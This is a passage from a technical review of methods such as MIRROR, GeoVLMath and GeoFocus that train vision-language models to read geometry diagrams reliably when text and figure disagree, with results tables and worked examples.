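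Reinforcement learning also does not always remove a model's dependence on familiar figures. Vision-R1, after both training stages, was the most accurate model in the table on textbook diagrams, but its accuracy fell 8.5 points when Chung and colleagues redrew them, the largest drop among the seven models.

Consistency is an indirect measure of robustness. Higher accuracy alone makes a model's answers match more often, and two identical wrong answers also count as consistent. Chung and colleagues had to use random sampling for models that otherwise fell into repetition, such as Vision-R1. Sampling can change an answer even when the diagram stays the same, so it may account for some of Vision-R1's low consistency after supervised fine-tuning.

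They acknowledge that the released models also differ in their data and settings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. Retraining one model with each method on matched data would isolate it, but they didn't have enough computing power.

They also asked the models short questions about single facts in each diagram. Reinforcement learning improved answers about which points lie on a line and which lines are parallel, but length labels and perpendicular lines remained hard, and those are the facts someone needs to find AD in the triangle problem.

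### Learning from another view of the same problem

MIRROR (Ye et al., July 2026) trains a model to solve a problem equally well from text or from a diagram. Each problem has a text-heavy view that states every fact, an image-heavy view that puts the facts in the diagram, and a combined view.

No single view is best for every problem. Before training, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct solved 29.6% of the training problems from text, 10.5% from the image-heavy view and 26.8% from both. Even so, the image-heavy view gave the best results on 38% of the problems. Ye and colleagues use the stronger view of each problem to teach the weaker one:

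1. The current model attempts the problem 16 times from each of the three views.
2. A program checks the final answers and selects the view with the most correct ones as the teacher.
3. The model, as the student, writes solutions from the text-heavy or image-heavy view and earns a reward for each correct final answer.
4. A slowly updated copy of the model receives the teacher view and calculates how probable it finds each token of the student's solution. It writes nothing itself.
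5. The student pays a small penalty where it gave a token a much higher probability than the teacher did.

Suppose the student model receives only the diagram of triangle ABD, misreads the right-angle mark, and writes "the right angle is at B". If the student gave "B" a probability of 60% and the teacher, whose text places the right angle at D, gives it 5%, the penalty for that token is based on ln(0.60/0.05), or about 2.5. A token to which both models assign the same probability adds no penalty. The reward for the final answer is given only once per solution, while the per-token penalty shows where the student misread the diagram.

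The student never copies a solution written from the teacher's view, because that solution might rely on sentences the student can't see. The teacher is a copy of the model that has to change slowly, since the student's training target would otherwise shift with every update. When Ye and colleagues used the current model as its own teacher, training became unstable after about 90 steps.

The table compares MIRROR with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same roughly 2,000 problems. Accuracy is in percent for a single attempt.

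| Training of Qwen3-VL-4B | Selected problems, image-heavy | Selected problems, text-heavy | Random problems, image-heavy | Random problems, text-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 32.9 | 35.4 | 35.9 |
| Reinforcement, image-heavy view | 20.4 | 41.1 | 39.1 | 39.8 |
| Reinforcement, both views | 18.0 | 39.2 | 36.9 | 39.2 |
| MIRROR | 23.6 | 45.7 | 39.4 | 41.3 |

Simply mixing both views into training did worse than training on the image-heavy view alone. MIRROR did best. With it, the share of training problems that the model could solve from either view rose from 42.5% to 60.7%, compared with 53.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the selected image-heavy problems was 23.6% when the teacher was chosen separately for each problem, and 19.1% when the text-heavy view was always the teacher.

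The selected problems favor MIRROR, because Ye and colleagues kept only those on which the untrained model almost always failed in exactly one of the two restricted views. On the random problems, MIRROR beat ordinary training on the image-heavy view by just 0.3 points with images and 1.5 with text. With 309 problems in that set, 0.3 points is about one problem. MIRROR did better with the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, raising its accuracy on random image-heavy problems from 37.0% to 41.7%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 30.1%.

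The method also works on charts, with the underlying data table as the text view. Accuracy from chart images rose from 58.5% to 63.7%, two points more than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

MIRROR depends on the views of a problem being consistent. If they lead to different answers, the training treats the model as having misread the less successful view. This works because Ye and colleagues discarded diagrams that didn't match their problems. With a misprinted diagram, the same signal would push the model to report what the text states even though the picture shows something else. The training doesn't reward the model for comparing its two inputs or reporting that they disagree.

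### Rewarding text that matches a diagram

Guo, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *GeoVLMath*, trained a model to compare text with diagrams, though for another purpose. Their problems are in solid geometry, where a solver often has to add auxiliary lines, such as a diagonal of a pyramid's base. The solving model describes these lines in words. A separate reward model receives the original diagram, the description and a reference diagram with the correct lines drawn in. It writes a short justification and scores how well the description matches the reference diagram, from 0 to 1.

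The reward model learned from both accurate and false descriptions. To produce the false ones, Guo and colleagues wrote rules that delete part of a construction, move an intersection, connect the wrong points or add irrelevant lines. A language model then turned the results into varied, natural sentences. If the right description has AC meet BD at O, for example, a false one might have AC meet a different line there. Because the false description reads just as well, the reward model has to use the diagram to reject it.

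The reward model was right on 98.18% of 330 test examples. However, another vision-language model assigned the target scores, so this figure measures only agreement with that model on the kinds of errors seen in training.

The solving model's total reward is 0.1 × the match score + 0.9 × the answer score, where the answer score is 1 or 0, so a correct answer with entirely wrong lines still receives 0.9. The table shows what this adds, in percent, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 302 problems.

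| Training | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 15.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 3.6 | 15.8 |
| Then a reward for answers only | 7.8 | 22.9 |
| Then a reward for answers and similar wording | 7.5 | 20.4 |
| Then a reward for answers and a match with the diagram | 10.3 | 26.1 |

Comparing the description with a reference text instead of a reference diagram gave slightly worse results than not scoring the description at all. Guo and colleagues found that this version wrote fluent descriptions that didn't fit the figure. The diagram-based reward did best, but it beat rewarding answers alone by only 2.4 points in one attempt, or about seven problems. The trained model was still far behind Gemini 2.5 Flash, which solved 73.5%.

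Guo and colleagues came closer to testing false text in a pilot study, where they gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Gemini 2.5 Flash correct auxiliary lines, incorrect ones or none. Both models did worst with the incorrect lines. The pilot was meant to motivate the method and used models that hadn't received the new training, so it doesn't show whether the training helps a model resist a false description.

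The reward model can't check an ordinary problem for contradictions either, because it requires a reference diagram, which a student with a faulty worksheet doesn't have.

### Fewer errors in reading the diagram

In *GeoFocus*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied false text, trained models directly on diagrams. In the first stage, a model learns to list each point's coordinates, the points each line connects and each circle's radius. In the second, it learns from 80,000 questions about details such as midpoints, angles and perpendicular lines. A program generated the diagrams, so the correct answers are known. Unlike the symbolic systems, GeoFocus doesn't write out a list of relations when it solves a problem.

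The team then inspected Qwen3-VL-4B's solutions to 200 problems and counted errors in reading the diagram, even when the final answer was right. Global errors concern how the parts of the figure are connected, and local errors concern properties such as a length or a right angle.

| Training | Problems with a reading error | Global errors | Local errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 118 | 94 | 49 |
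| Connections only | 101 | 71 | 47 |
| Details only | 101 | 75 | 42 |
| Both | 80 | 67 | 35 |

GeoFocus raised accuracy on three geometry benchmarks by an average of 4.9 points over reinforcement learning alone, but it still got 40% of the problems wrong. On *MathVerse*, it also lost less accuracy than its base model as information moved from the text to the diagram.

### Stronger image evidence or less weight on text

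Under the cue combination rule, training could make a model follow the diagram either by strengthening the evidence it gets from the image or by reducing the weight it gives to text. GeoFocus should mainly strengthen the evidence from the image. The fine-tuning on false text seems to have reduced the weight given to text, since LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed false descriptions much less but became no better at answering from photographs alone.

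In the earlier invented triangle example, the prior was −0.5, the text evidence was 4 and the image evidence was −2. With both weights at 1, these add up to a preference of 1.5 for √41. Doubling the image evidence gives −0.5 + 4 − 4 = −0.5, so the model switches to 3. Halving the text weight instead also switches the answer to 3, because −0.5 + 2 − 2 = −0.5.

The two changes have the same effect on this contradiction but different effects on problems whose text and diagram agree. Lowering the text weight also makes accurate text less useful, as happened to LLaVA-NeXT-7B on documents, while strengthening the image evidence does not. MIRROR's effect is harder to predict because it improves reading from both sources. If it also raised the text evidence from 4 to 5, the preference would be 0.5 and the model would answer √41 again.

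Reading the diagram better may not be enough. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that open models often represent an object's colour correctly but still name a different one. Researchers could test whether the same happens with geometry by changing one fact in the text of Ye and colleagues' paired problems, keeping the diagrams, and comparing the models before and after training.
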